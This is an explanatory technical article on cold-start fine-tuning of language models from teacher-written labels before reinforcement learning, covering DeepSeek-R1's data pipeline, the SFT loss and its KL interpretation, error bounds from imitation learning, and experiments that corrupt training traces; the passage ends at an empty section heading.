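# What teacher-written labels can and cannot guarantee in cold-start fine-tuning

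## What is a cold start from teacher-written labels?

In language model training, a cold start is a short round of imitation that prepares a model for reinforcement learning. Developers collect a set of worked solutions, often only a few thousand, and train the model to reproduce them. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward for each correct one. People could write the worked solutions, but that is slow and expensive, so a stronger model, called the teacher, often writes them instead. The model in training, usually a smaller one, is called the student. A teacher label is a solution that the teacher writes for the student to imitate.

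The word "label" comes from supervised learning, where it means the right answer for an example, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat. A teacher label is less assured of being right, because it is the output of another model, which makes mistakes, and no trusted source has confirmed it. An older name for it is "pseudo-label", because developers train on it as if it were true.

### One problem and its label

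Take an invented problem about a shop that sells apples. The training example has three parts.

| Part | Text | What the student does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A shop has 23 apples. It sells 8 and then takes delivery of 6. How many does it have now? Give the result after the word "Answer". | Reads it |
| Trace | The shop starts with 23 apples. It sells 8, and 23 − 8 = 15. The delivery adds 6, and 15 + 6 = 21. | Must reproduce it |
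| Tagged answer | Answer: 21 | Must reproduce it |

The trace is the written reasoning before an answer. The tag, here a word and a colon, lets a simple program find the answer. Real projects often use opening and closing markers, with one pair around the reasoning and another around the answer.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the student to imitate the teacher's labels. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. SFT goes through the label one token at a time and adjusts the student to make the teacher's token more probable, given the prompt and the preceding part of the label. After "23 − 8 =", for example, the student should give "15" a higher probability than before. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (Kou, Chen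 and colleagues, 2026) begins this way. It queries the teacher once per prompt, keeps the response as the target and fine-tunes a small model on it, which it describes as standard cold-start practice.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the student gets the prompt without a solution and writes an attempt. A verifier, which for this problem can be a few lines of code, compares the number after the tag with 21 and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the better-rewarded attempts more probable. A student that adds the 6 before subtracting the 8 gets the full reward, although SFT on the label above would have pushed it away from that order. A student that reaches 21 through faulty reasoning also gets the full reward.

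### Why reinforcement learning needs a start

RL of this kind can only strengthen what the student already does some of the time. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With eight attempts, this probability is about 8% for p = 0.01 and about 94% for p = 0.3.

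Both values of p are invented, and the calculation assumes that all problems are equally hard. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the calculation overstates how many the student will solve at least once. For example, a student may average 30% because it always solves three problems in ten and never solves the other seven. It will succeed on only 30% of the problems, however many times it tries.

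Many RL methods need a mix of successes and failures. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the student makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt is weighted by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If all eight attempts in a group fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the group contributes no signal. *ThinkPrior* (2026), a paper on choosing training problems, puts the chance of a mixed group of eight at 0.992 when the success rate p is 0.5, and at 0.337 when p is either 0.05 or 0.95. A higher success rate therefore helps a struggling student, but stops helping once the problems become easy.

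More attempts would also help, but *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a paper on long agent tasks, shows that the number needed grows in inverse proportion to the success probability. In its example, bringing the risk of a uniform group below 5% takes at least 299 attempts per task, which corresponds to p = 0.01. In *From Imitation to Reward Discovery*, Qiao, He and colleagues (2026) call this whole difficulty the "cold-start challenge" and note that SFT is a common warm-up for it.

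Adding easier problems can also help when a model never earns a reward. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a model of 1.5 billion parameters a path-finding puzzle on a star-shaped graph with ten arms, each ten nodes long. The model never found the path. Its success rate stayed at zero under plain RL and under three more elaborate methods, including two that reward intermediate steps. Prakash and Buvanesh had deliberately ruled out SFT to see what else might work, and they succeeded by mixing in smaller graphs with five arms of five nodes. Two other easy variants, one with only two arms and one with very short arms, did not help. Every method succeeded on a graph with three arms of three nodes, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training. RL therefore needs some early successes, and teacher labels are one way to provide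 them. A strong enough model may already produce them on its own. The company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that RL without any SFT raised its large base model's score from 15.6% to 71.0% on the problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition.

A cold start can also teach the student the output format, which the verifier relies on to find the answer before checking it. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a base model that did not reliably write the required tags, which made the reward ambiguous, and uses SFT as a "format warm start" to fix this. The effect can be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a student gets the apple problem right 40% of the time but writes the tag in only one attempt out of ten. If the two are independent, it gets a reward on 4% of its attempts, and its chance of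 at least one reward in eight attempts is 28%, compared with 98% if it always wrote the tag. Teaching it only to write the tag every time would raise its reward tenfold without improving its arithmetic.

### Preparation, or the whole of training

Distillation means training a student on a teacher's outputs or probabilities. A cold start from teacher labels is one kind of distillation, but much distillation is not a cold start because no RL follows it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists the two as separate kinds of pipeline. *DeepSeek-R1* describes both. The main model was trained on thousands of examples to prepare it for RL. Six smaller models were trained on about 800,000 examples without RL, although DeepSeek expected RL to improve them substantially. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) treats SFT alone as the practical choice for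 smaller models, since strong teachers can supply many well-formed traces.

SFT may use the same loss function whether it is the whole of training or a cold start for RL, but bad labels can have different effects. If training ends with SFT, whatever the student learns from a bad label stays in the finished model. After a cold start, RL may correct it, but it may not. A developer can judge a distilled model by its score when SFT ends, whereas a cold start succeeds only if it makes the RL that follows go better. Qiao and colleagues point out that a student that imitates its teacher more closely will not necessarily learn faster during RL.

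### Where teacher labels come from

Pseudo-labels originally came from the network being trained rather than from a separate teacher. In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee (2013) had a few labelled images of handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones. For each unlabelled image, Lee used the class that the network currently thought most probable as the training label. With 600 labelled images, this cut the test error from 8.57% to 5.03%. The weight of the pseudo-labels in the loss started at zero and rose slowly, because too much weight too early disturbed learning even on the images with true labels. Ordinary SFT on teacher labels doesn't phase the labels in this way. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) also counts student-teacher arrangements as pseudo-labelling, so the term still fits labels written by a teacher.

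Lee's labels were hard labels, which give only one class per image. A soft label keeps the teacher's probability for every class. In the apple problem, a teacher that has just written "23 − 8 =" might give "15" a probability of 0.97, give "16" a probability of 0.02, and divide the remaining 0.01 among the other tokens. The hard label is just "15". If q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) is the student's, the loss at that position is −Σ q(v) log p(v), summed over the vocabulary. With a hard label, q is 1 for "15" and 0 for every other token, so the loss reduces to −log p("15").

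Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the classic argument for soft labels. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but still one many times larger than its probability of being a carrot. Such ratios carry information about how the teacher generalises. To bring out these ratios, Hinton et al. flattened the teacher's probabilities with a "temperature" setting and trained the student to match the result. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors after ordinary training and 74 after training on soft labels from a larger network, which itself made 67.

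Text complicates this because a translation or solution involves a long series of choices, which makes the number of possible outputs astronomical. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wanted a student that matched its teacher on whole sentences. Summing over every possible sentence is infeasible, so they had the teacher search for its most probable output and trained the student on that sentence as a hard label. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss in quality. They acknowledged that the method is crude, reporting that for German and English the chosen sentence held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Most teacher labels today are also single texts, so each shows only a small part of what the teacher might have written.

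Part of the reason is that soft labels require the teacher's probabilities, and a developer who uses a teacher over the internet may get only its text. Developers who control both models can also use the probabilities. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a model for personal devices, describes SFT followed by a stage in which the teacher supplies a full distribution for each token of text that the student has written.

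In 2022, labels began to include the teacher's written reasoning, called a trace. *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (Magister, Mallinson and colleagues, 2022) reports that fine-tuning a smaller model on reasoning written by PaLM 540B, a large Google model, raised its accuracy on grade-school word problems from 8.11% to 21.99%. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (Ho, Schmid and Yun, 2022) describes a three-step procedure that developers still follow: the teacher writes a solution, a filter discards it if the final answer is wrong, and the student trains on what remains. On one set of arithmetic problems, a student with 6.7 billion parameters reached 33% when trained this way, against 15% when trained on answers alone. On a test of common sense, however, the same student scored 57% with traces and 76% with answers alone.

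The current use of "cold start" comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), which applies the phrase to both the unstable early phase of RL and the data collected to avoid it. People still use it in both senses. Some of DeepSeek's examples were outputs of its earlier RL-only model that people had cleaned up, rather than outputs of a stronger teacher. Using a stronger teacher became common as others adapted cold-start fine-tuning to small models.

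### A routine step and an open question

By 2026 the cold start is a routine step. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) observes that recent pipelines that use self-training or a teacher's feedback on the student's own text "almost always include" a small supervised cold start. *TRACE* (2026), which trains an agent to diagnose causes, used Claude Opus 4.8 as the teacher and kept 1,200 of its runs, all with a final diagnosis that matched the known one. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026), on image generation, collected 1,000 runs from GPT-5.5 and, where the teacher had edited an image, kept only the edits that improved it. Both projects used RL after the cold start.

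In both projects, checking the labels meant checking the teacher's work. For the apple problem, a check might confirm that the answer is 21, and perhaps that each line of the trace is correct. A student trained on this label may learn to subtract and add, or it may learn that apple stories call for two short equations and the word "Answer". *Probing to Refine* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes distilled models that can solve 5 − 2 = 3 but often fail on the inverse, 3 + 2 = 5. This can happen even when the labels are correct. A developer who has verified a thousand labels knows something about a thousand of the teacher's texts, but it is less clear how well that knowledge predicts what the student will do on a problem that has no label.

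## How are the labels made, and what does training on them reward?

To make teacher labels, a developer chooses prompts, samples the teacher's responses, discards those that fail a check, often rewrites the rest, and puts them into a fixed template before training the model on them. DeepSeek describes these steps for its own cold start in unusual detail in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of its paper.

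### DeepSeek's recipe

DeepSeek gathered thousands of reasoning prompts and sampled several traces for each from the teacher, R1-Zero, which it had trained by RL alone. It sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which it considers relatively high. Temperature is the same setting that Hinton and colleagues used to flatten probabilities. At 1.0 a model samples from its unchanged probabilities, and lower values concentrate the samples on the most likely tokens. Variety helps at this stage because a prompt can stay in the set as long as one of its traces passes the check.

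For maths, the check used the algebra library sympy to parse the final answer and compare it with the known one, so that x(x + 1) and x² + x can count as equal. Simple rules also removed traces that were repetitive or mixed languages. Neither the check nor the rules tested whether the intermediate steps were sound.

Checking code requires tests rather than answers. DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two programming-contest sites whose original test cases are not public. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs to generate candidate tests. DeepSeek ran these tests on existing submissions, dropped the ones that failed correct submissions, and then selected tests that caught faulty submissions.

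DeepSeek then had R1-Zero's traces rewritten, because they were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Human annotators first rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style. DeepSeek used these as examples in a prompt for DeepSeek-V3, which rewrote more traces the same way, with instructions such as "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question." People then checked the output again. R1-Zero's closing summary contained only the final answer, so V3 also wrote a readable solution from each trace. DeepSeek instructed it not to add reasoning steps or try the problem itself. For sums as simple as 1 + 1, V3 wrote the whole response from a few examples, to keep it short.

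In a finished label, the line of reasoning comes from R1-Zero, much of the wording from V3, and the style from the annotators, whose examples V3 copied. DeepSeek calls the motive for this style "primarily product-driven" because it thinks users find reasoning more engaging in the first person. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns, whereas R1 writes "I" more often. DeepSeek concedes that this style "may elicit unwarranted trust from users", and attributes the vivid reasoning mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" rather than to human-like intelligence.

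The teacher here was no larger than the student. R1-Zero and R1 both start from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base and differ only in their later training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that after the cold start, the student scored 71.7% on IF-Eval, a test of following explicit instructions, compared with 46.6% for R1-Zero. On the 2024 competition problems, the student scored 59.0%, far above the base model but well below R1-Zero, whose score the revised paper gives as 77.9% rather than 71.0%. DeepSeek attributes the student's lower score to the small number of cold-start examples. The RL that followed raised it to 74.0%.

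### Other pipelines

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, notes that the R1 recipe is a loop in which SFT and RL alternate, and each stage supplies material for the next. DeepSeek sampled traces from its RL-trained checkpoint and kept the correct ones, which gave it about 600,000 reasoning examples for a second round of SFT. Smaller projects usually go through the loop once, with another company's model as the teacher.

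The amount of teacher data varies widely. *Solvent* (2026), which trains a model to plan the synthesis of molecules, fine-tuned for two epochs on 700 runs from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and began RL from the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out examples. *Marathoner* (2026), which covers very long agent tasks, gave 53,000 tasks to the teacher Kimi K3 in three harnesses, which are programs that let a model run commands and edit files. It kept the 40,820 runs that earned the task reward and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on them for five epochs.

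Strict checks discard the hard prompts first, because those are the ones the teacher fails. To address this, *TRACE* gave its teacher light hints about the root cause in difficult cases. This is a mild form of answer-visible generation, in which the teacher sees the correct answer before writing its reasoning. Both methods risk producing traces that rely on information the student will not have.

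Sampling the teacher also uses electricity and costs money. Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, had a 32-billion-parameter model write new responses to the prompts in existing datasets, then trained smaller models on them. For a one-billion-parameter student, the whole pipeline used 16.65 kWh with the new responses and 7.00 kWh with the original ones. The student retained only slightly more of the teacher's benchmark scores with the new responses, on average 71% against 69%. A 13-billion-parameter student did clearly worse with them, retaining 85% against 99%. Reusing one set of labels for many students lowers the energy use and cost per student, but it doesn't make the labels better.

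### The loss

Whatever the pipeline, training then minimises the same quantity. For one prompt and one label it is

L(θ) = −Σ m_t log p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t), summed over positions t = 1 to T.

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is the sequence of tokens before it. The student's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts, and p_θ is the probability the student gives to the next token. The mask m_t is 1 for tokens the student is trained to reproduce and 0 for the rest. *Aegis* (2025), which trains models to find faults in multi-agent systems, writes the loss this way so that only the response counts toward it. In the apple problem, the mask is 0 throughout the question about the shop and 1 from the first word of the trace to the final "21".

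With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A token adds 0.69 nats to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 nats if the probability is 0.99. Tokens with the same probability add the same loss, whatever their purpose. For example, "The" at the start of the trace adds as much as "15" after "23 − 8 =" if both have a probability of 0.5.

This can rank a worse student ahead of a better one. Suppose a label has 1,000 tokens, a single token decides whether the answer is right, and the teacher is almost certain of that token. One student matches the teacher on every other token but gives the decisive one a probability of only 0.01, so its loss is 4.6 nats higher than a perfect imitator's. Another student is as sure of the decisive token as the teacher is but phrases everything else slightly differently, which adds 0.01 nats for each of the other 999 tokens, or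 about 10 nats in total. The first student has the lower loss, even though it nearly always gets the problem wrong.

A label's length also affects its weight in training, regardless of its content. If the developer averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, a 6,000-token label has 300 times the weight of a 20-token label. Averaging within each label first gives every label equal weight, but then each token in a long label counts for less than each token in a short one.

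### What the perfect student would do

The loss on one label covers only one text. SFT's overall objective is the average loss over all the labels the pipeline might have produced.

Let q(y|x) be the probability that the finished label for prompt x is y. If the pipeline only filters, q has a simple form. Write q₀(y|x) for the teacher's own probability of writing y, and a(x,y) for the probability that the filter accepts it. Then

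q(y|x) = q₀(y|x) a(x,y) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the share of the teacher's responses to x that the filter accepts. Rewriting changes q again, usually in a way that nobody can write down.

The student's probability for a whole label is the product of its token probabilities, so the sum of logarithms in the loss is just −log p(y|x), where p is the student. Its average over labels is

−Σ q(y|x) log p(y|x) = −Σ q(y|x) log q(y|x) + Σ q(y|x) log [q(y|x) / p(y|x)].

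Adding and subtracting Σ q log q gives the right-hand side. The first term is the entropy of the labels, which measures how varied they are and which the student cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p), which is zero when the student's distribution equals q and positive otherwise. Minimising the average loss therefore means minimising KL(q‖p). *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the same steps in reverse, from the KL to the ordinary SFT loss on a single sampled response.

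The perfect student therefore reproduces the distribution of the teacher's labels after filtering and rewriting. Correctness affects training only through the filter. If the labels for some kind of problem are right 90% of the time, the perfect student is also right 90% of the time and makes the same mistakes in the same proportions. A student that never made those mistakes would give the wrong labels a probability of zero, so its average loss would be infinite. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) gives a related warning that traces are not ground truth about how to reach an answer.

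The filter also changes which prompts the average covers. A prompt with Z(x) = 0 drops out of the training data entirely. If a developer keeps every accepted response, easy prompts get many more labels than hard ones and so have more weight in the student's training.

All of this concerns an average over far more labels than anyone will collect. Real training uses one or a few labels per prompt, and a student that passes over them several times can memorise them. Its loss on the training labels then falls below the entropy and becomes a poor guide to KL. This is a reason to track the loss on held-out labels, as the *Solvent* developers did.

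Even a held-out loss is hard to interpret, because it depends on both how well the student imitates the labels and how varied the labels are. A loss of 0.4 nats per token could come from a poor imitator of predictable labels or a nearly perfect imitator of varied ones. Yan and colleagues sampled 50,000 maths responses from gpt-oss-120b at a temperature of 0.6 and another 50,000 at 1.0, then trained a four-billion-parameter student on each set. The student trained on the more varied set had a higher loss throughout, but it scored 1.4 points better on the 2024 competition problems and 4.2 points better on those from 2025. Choosing the dataset with the lower training loss would therefore have produced the weaker student.

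Separating the two terms requires the teacher's probabilities. For this reason, *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) says that KL cannot in general be estimated from data, except in distillation from a teacher whose probabilities are available. This exception does not cover labels that have been rewritten, as in DeepSeek's pipeline, but it still covers labels that have only been filtered, because Z(x) is just an acceptance rate and can be roughly estimated from a few dozen samples.

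### What a low loss guarantees

Suppose the developer does know the KL. How many wrong answers can the student then give?

Mark every possible response to a prompt as right or wrong. The student's error rate is the total probability that p gives to the wrong responses, and the filtered teacher's is the total that q gives to them. These totals can differ by at most the total variation distance, ½ Σ |q(y|x) − p(y|x)|, which is the largest gap in probability that the two distributions can have over any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that this distance is at most √(KL/2). Hence

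student error ≤ filtered-teacher error + √(KL/2).

The same holds on average over prompts, with KL as the average per response. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, state a bound of the same form using the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are.

The bound holds only if the prompts come from the same distribution as those that passed the filter and the student samples at temperature 1.0, because any other temperature changes p. It also requires the filtered teacher's true error rate, but a developer usually knows only that every label passed the verifier.

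With those conditions met, a KL of 0.02 nats per response gives a useful guarantee. The student's error rate can exceed the labels' error rate by at most the square root of half the KL, which here is √0.01 = 0.10. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the student is wrong at most 15% of the time. But the KL for a response is the sum of the KLs at each token, so a small KL per token can add up to a large one over a long response.

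| KL per token (nats) | Tokens in the response | KL per response (nats) | Most that imperfect imitation can add to the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 0.001 | 6,094 | 6.1 | No useful limit |

At 1,000 tokens, the same labels, with 5% errors, guarantee only that the student is wrong at most 76% of the time. The last row uses the average length of the maths examples in DeepSeek's second round of SFT. At that length, the student would need a KL of about 0.000003 nats per token to bring the limit on its error rate back to 0.10.

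The student may succeed even when the guarantee is useless. KL counts every difference in wording, so a student may differ from its teacher by several nats per response and still get every answer right. For a cold start, the student only needs to be right in some of its attempts.

Chen and colleagues study a quantity that fits this need better, which they call the coverage profile. It is the probability, over responses drawn from the labels' distribution q, that q(y|x) is at least N times p(y|x). A small value means that the student rarely gives much less probability than q does to a response the teacher would write. KL is the average of log(q/p), and the coverage profile describes the upper tail of log(q/p). The coverage profile at N is at most KL / (log N − 1) when N is larger than about 2.7. For the KL of 1.0 nat that guaranteed so little in the table, the bound at N = 1,000 is 1/5.9,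 or 0.17. So for at least 83% of responses drawn from q, the student's probability is more than a thousandth of the probability under q.

They prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which the model makes N attempts and keeps the best. For RL methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, KL grew in proportion to the length of the response, while coverage did not. KL also sometimes kept improving during training while coverage got worse, and the checkpoint with the lowest KL was not the best one for best-of-N. This was a small artificial task, but the results give some reason to doubt the usual practice of starting RL from the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss.

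### Leaving the teacher's path

The loss scores each of the student's predictions given the teacher's text up to that point, but in use the student predicts from its own text. If it writes "23 − 8 = 16" in the apple problem, it has to continue from a line that appears in none of the labels, and it has had no training on what to do next. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Yan and colleagues report signs of it in distilled models, whose responses often differ in length from the training labels and sometimes reach unfamiliar states that lead to wrong answers.

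The theory comes from robotics and driving, where a program learns from an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors there can compound, so that the gap between learner and expert grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem. Let the task have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let the learner disagree with the expert at a rate of ε in the situations that the expert meets. Then

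learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε.

At each step, the learner has about an ε chance of making its first mistake. After that, it may be in a situation the expert never encountered, and in the worst case it incurs the maximum loss at every remaining step. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and it can affect up to T steps.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows 10 units of extra cost, whereas isolated mistakes would add only 0.1. Ross and colleagues cite Kääriäinen's sequence-prediction example, in which this growth occurs. Their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 steps at this error rate when the predictor reads its own output instead of the correct one.

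A maths response usually gets one mark, for the final answer, so a mistake along the way can lower the score by at most one. This reduces the bound from T²ε to Tε. For 1,000 tokens and ε = 0.001, the bound is 1, which is the whole mark, so the theorem still gives no useful guarantee.

The damage a mistake does depends on whether the learner can recover from it. Ross and colleagues show that if the expert could limit the damage of any single mistake to u, and the learner has an error rate of ε in the situations its own actions lead to, the total extra damage over T steps is at most uTε. Their remedy, DAgger, is to run the learner, ask the expert what it would have done in each situation, and add the answers to the training set. On-policy distillation applies this idea to language models. An ordinary cold start has no such step, but its labels may still contain recoveries. DeepSeek preferred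 traces with reflection and verification, and a trace in which the teacher corrects its own mistake shows the student one way to recover.

For fourteen years the quadratic bound was the standard argument against plain imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the problem lies in how one measures the learner's error. The older analysis counts disagreements per step and averages them. On that measure, one fatal mistake somewhere in a label of 1,000 tokens registers as an error rate of only 0.001. The logarithmic loss adds up over the whole label instead, so minimising it fits the distribution of complete responses. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

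expert's reward − learner's reward ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

R is the largest total reward, which is 1 for a single mark. |Π| is the number of models training could choose from, and n is the number of labels. The length T does not appear in the formula.

Foster and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, which can stay small on long responses where KL becomes large. The table above may therefore overstate how far a student is from its teacher. For example, a student whose KL per response is 6 nats may be much closer to its teacher than the bound √(KL/2) guarantees.

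The assumptions are heavy, however:

- The set Π must contain the teacher itself, so some setting of the student's parameters must reproduce the teacher exactly.
- The total reward must not grow with length. A single mark for the answer satisfies this.
- The complexity of Π must not grow with length either. Language models qualify more or less, because they use the same parameters at every position.
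- Training must find the model in Π with the lowest loss.

The result is weaker for teachers that do not always act the same way, such as one sampled at a temperature of 1.0. When there is a single mark, the gap still doesn't depend on length, but it may shrink only with the square root of n, so halving it could take four times as many labels rather than twice as many. The theorem establishes that length alone need not ruin imitation, but its formula doesn't give a useful estimate of the gap. Counted naively, the logarithm of |Π| for a model with billions of parameters is in the billions, and dividing that by a few thousand labels leaves a bound far above 1.

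Foster and colleagues tested this by training networks to imitate other networks of the same architecture. Longer tasks did not make the imitator noticeably worse at controlling a simulated walking figure or playing an Atari game, but they did make it worse at a language task that involved closing a series of open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues suggest that longer bracket sequences require a more complex expert, which gives the imitator more to learn. Long mathematical reasoning is plausibly more like the bracket task than the walking task.

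When a small student learns from a large teacher, the first assumption fails and the dependence on length returns. Rohatgi and colleagues, who name distillation into a weaker student as one such case, measure the squared Hellinger distance between student and teacher. They construct problems in which some available student is within ε² of the teacher, but SFT, which trains on the logarithmic loss, returns one whose distance is on the order of ε² times the length. They also prove that no objective that adds up losses token by token can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case. Other methods could in principle, but the one they analyse is computationally impractical.

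DeepSeek's cold start was a favourable case by this standard, because the student had the same architecture as R1-Zero and could have matched it exactly with the right parameters. After training on a few thousand labels, the student still scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on the competition problems. The nine-billion-parameter student in *Marathoner* had many more labels, but there is no reason to think any setting of its parameters would reproduce Kimi K3.

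## Does the student learn a format or a skill?

A student that imitates the apple label could learn three things. One is the template, which puts the reasoning first, then the word "Answer", a colon and a number. Another is how to organise the reasoning, such as handling the sale and the delivery separately, checking a total, or going back when a line looks wrong. The last is knowledge of the task, such as that a delivery adds to the stock or that 23 − 8 is 15. A label with a wrong number can still teach the template and perhaps the organisation, but it can't teach the right number. How much label errors matter therefore depends on which of these the student lacks.

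### Measuring template, organisation and knowledge

The template is easy to measure because a program can check it. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, give a model partial credit for writing both pairs of tags, putting them in the right order, and producing a readable list with no blank entries. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, give 0.1 points for correct tags and 0.9 for a correct answer. When they trained a small model on Sudoku with RL alone, its reward stuck at 0.1, the reward for correct tags and a wrong answer.

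Measuring how a model organises its reasoning requires examining its traces. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviours in each trace: checking a result, abandoning a failing approach (backtracking), setting an intermediate goal, and working backwards from the target. *ReJump* (2025) represents a trace as a tree with jumps between its parts, and gives two models one score for how similar their trees are and another for how similar their jumps are. In its experiments, distillation moved the student closer to the teacher on both scores. This is evidence that students learn some of their teacher's organisation, but it doesn't show that this helps them.

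Checking the facts in a trace requires an outside reference. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) compares each step of a medical trace with textbook passages and reports the share of steps that agree, which it calls the Knowledge Index. A separate measure, Information Gain, tracks how much each step reduces another model's uncertainty about the correct answer. A false step can still have a high Information Gain if it makes that model more confident in the correct answer.

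### Damaging the labels on purpose

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, studied what the student needs by damaging the labels in different ways. Their student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and their teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote 4,618 maths traces with correct answers. They trained a fresh copy of the student on each version of the labels and tested it on four sets of maths problems. For one version, they replaced the correct traces with about the same number that ended in a wrong answer.

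| Labels | Average score, four tests (%) | Score on the 2024 competition problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 | 40.0 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 | 30.0 |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 | 33.3 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 | 30.0 |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 23.3 |
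| All steps deleted | 49.5 | 13.3 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 | 10.0 |

For the last three rows, another model cut each trace into steps wherever the teacher checked itself or changed its approach. The written-up solution after the trace stayed intact, so a student trained with all steps deleted still saw a correct worked solution, yet it ended up worse than the untrained student. Shuffling the steps removed the benefit of training, while training on wrong final answers lowered the score by only 3.2 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its individual steps has little effect.

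A student can copy the manner of reasoning well without gaining the benefit, so counting words like "wait" is a poor measure of how well its reasoning is organised. After training on examples with 67% of the reasoning steps deleted, the student used such words 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, but its average score fell to 53.5. After training on shuffled steps, it opened over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

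### Does content really not matter?

The score of 2.7 is hard to reconcile with the claim that content has little effect. The frequency of correct digits in the labels helps explain the drop from 62.0 to 2.7. When 70% of the digits are random, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time, because 30% of digits are untouched and a tenth of the random ones are right by chance. Each other digit appears 7% of the time. A student that fits these labels perfectly, and can tell from the context which digit belongs there, still ranks the correct one first. When all the digits are random, each has a 10% chance and the labels contain no arithmetic. Unlike these random errors, a teacher's mistakes can repeat. If a teacher always gets a formula wrong in the same way, the wrong version is the most probable one in its labels.

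The words "structure" and "content" also overlap. The steps in a shuffled trace were all fine in their original place, but each one may now rely on a result that has not appeared yet. Fully random digits cause a similar problem, because no line follows from the one before. Both results fit a narrower claim, that most steps have to follow from earlier ones.

The wrong-answer result has a different weakness. Li and colleagues did not match the wrong traces to the correct ones by problem, and a teacher usually fails on harder problems. They had chosen difficult problems because earlier work suggested that these make better training data, so the benefit of harder problems may offset some of the harm from wrong answers. The 3.2-point drop is also uncertain. The student trained on wrong answers solved nine of the 30 competition problems instead of 12, and those three problems account for 2.5 of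 the 3.2 points. The shuffling result is more reliable because the score fell on all four tests.

The biggest limitation is that this student needed very little teaching. Before any training it scored 84.8% on MATH-500, a standard set of competition-style problems, and its teacher was no larger. Li and colleagues also tried best-of-N sampling on untrained models and found that one attempt after fine-tuning did as well as roughly 2 to 16 attempts before it. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved under 10% of one olympiad set even with eight attempts, gained very little from the correct traces. The labels seem to have made an existing ability more reliable, and a student can learn to use an ability more reliably from a trace with mistakes in it.

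### Smaller students, and code

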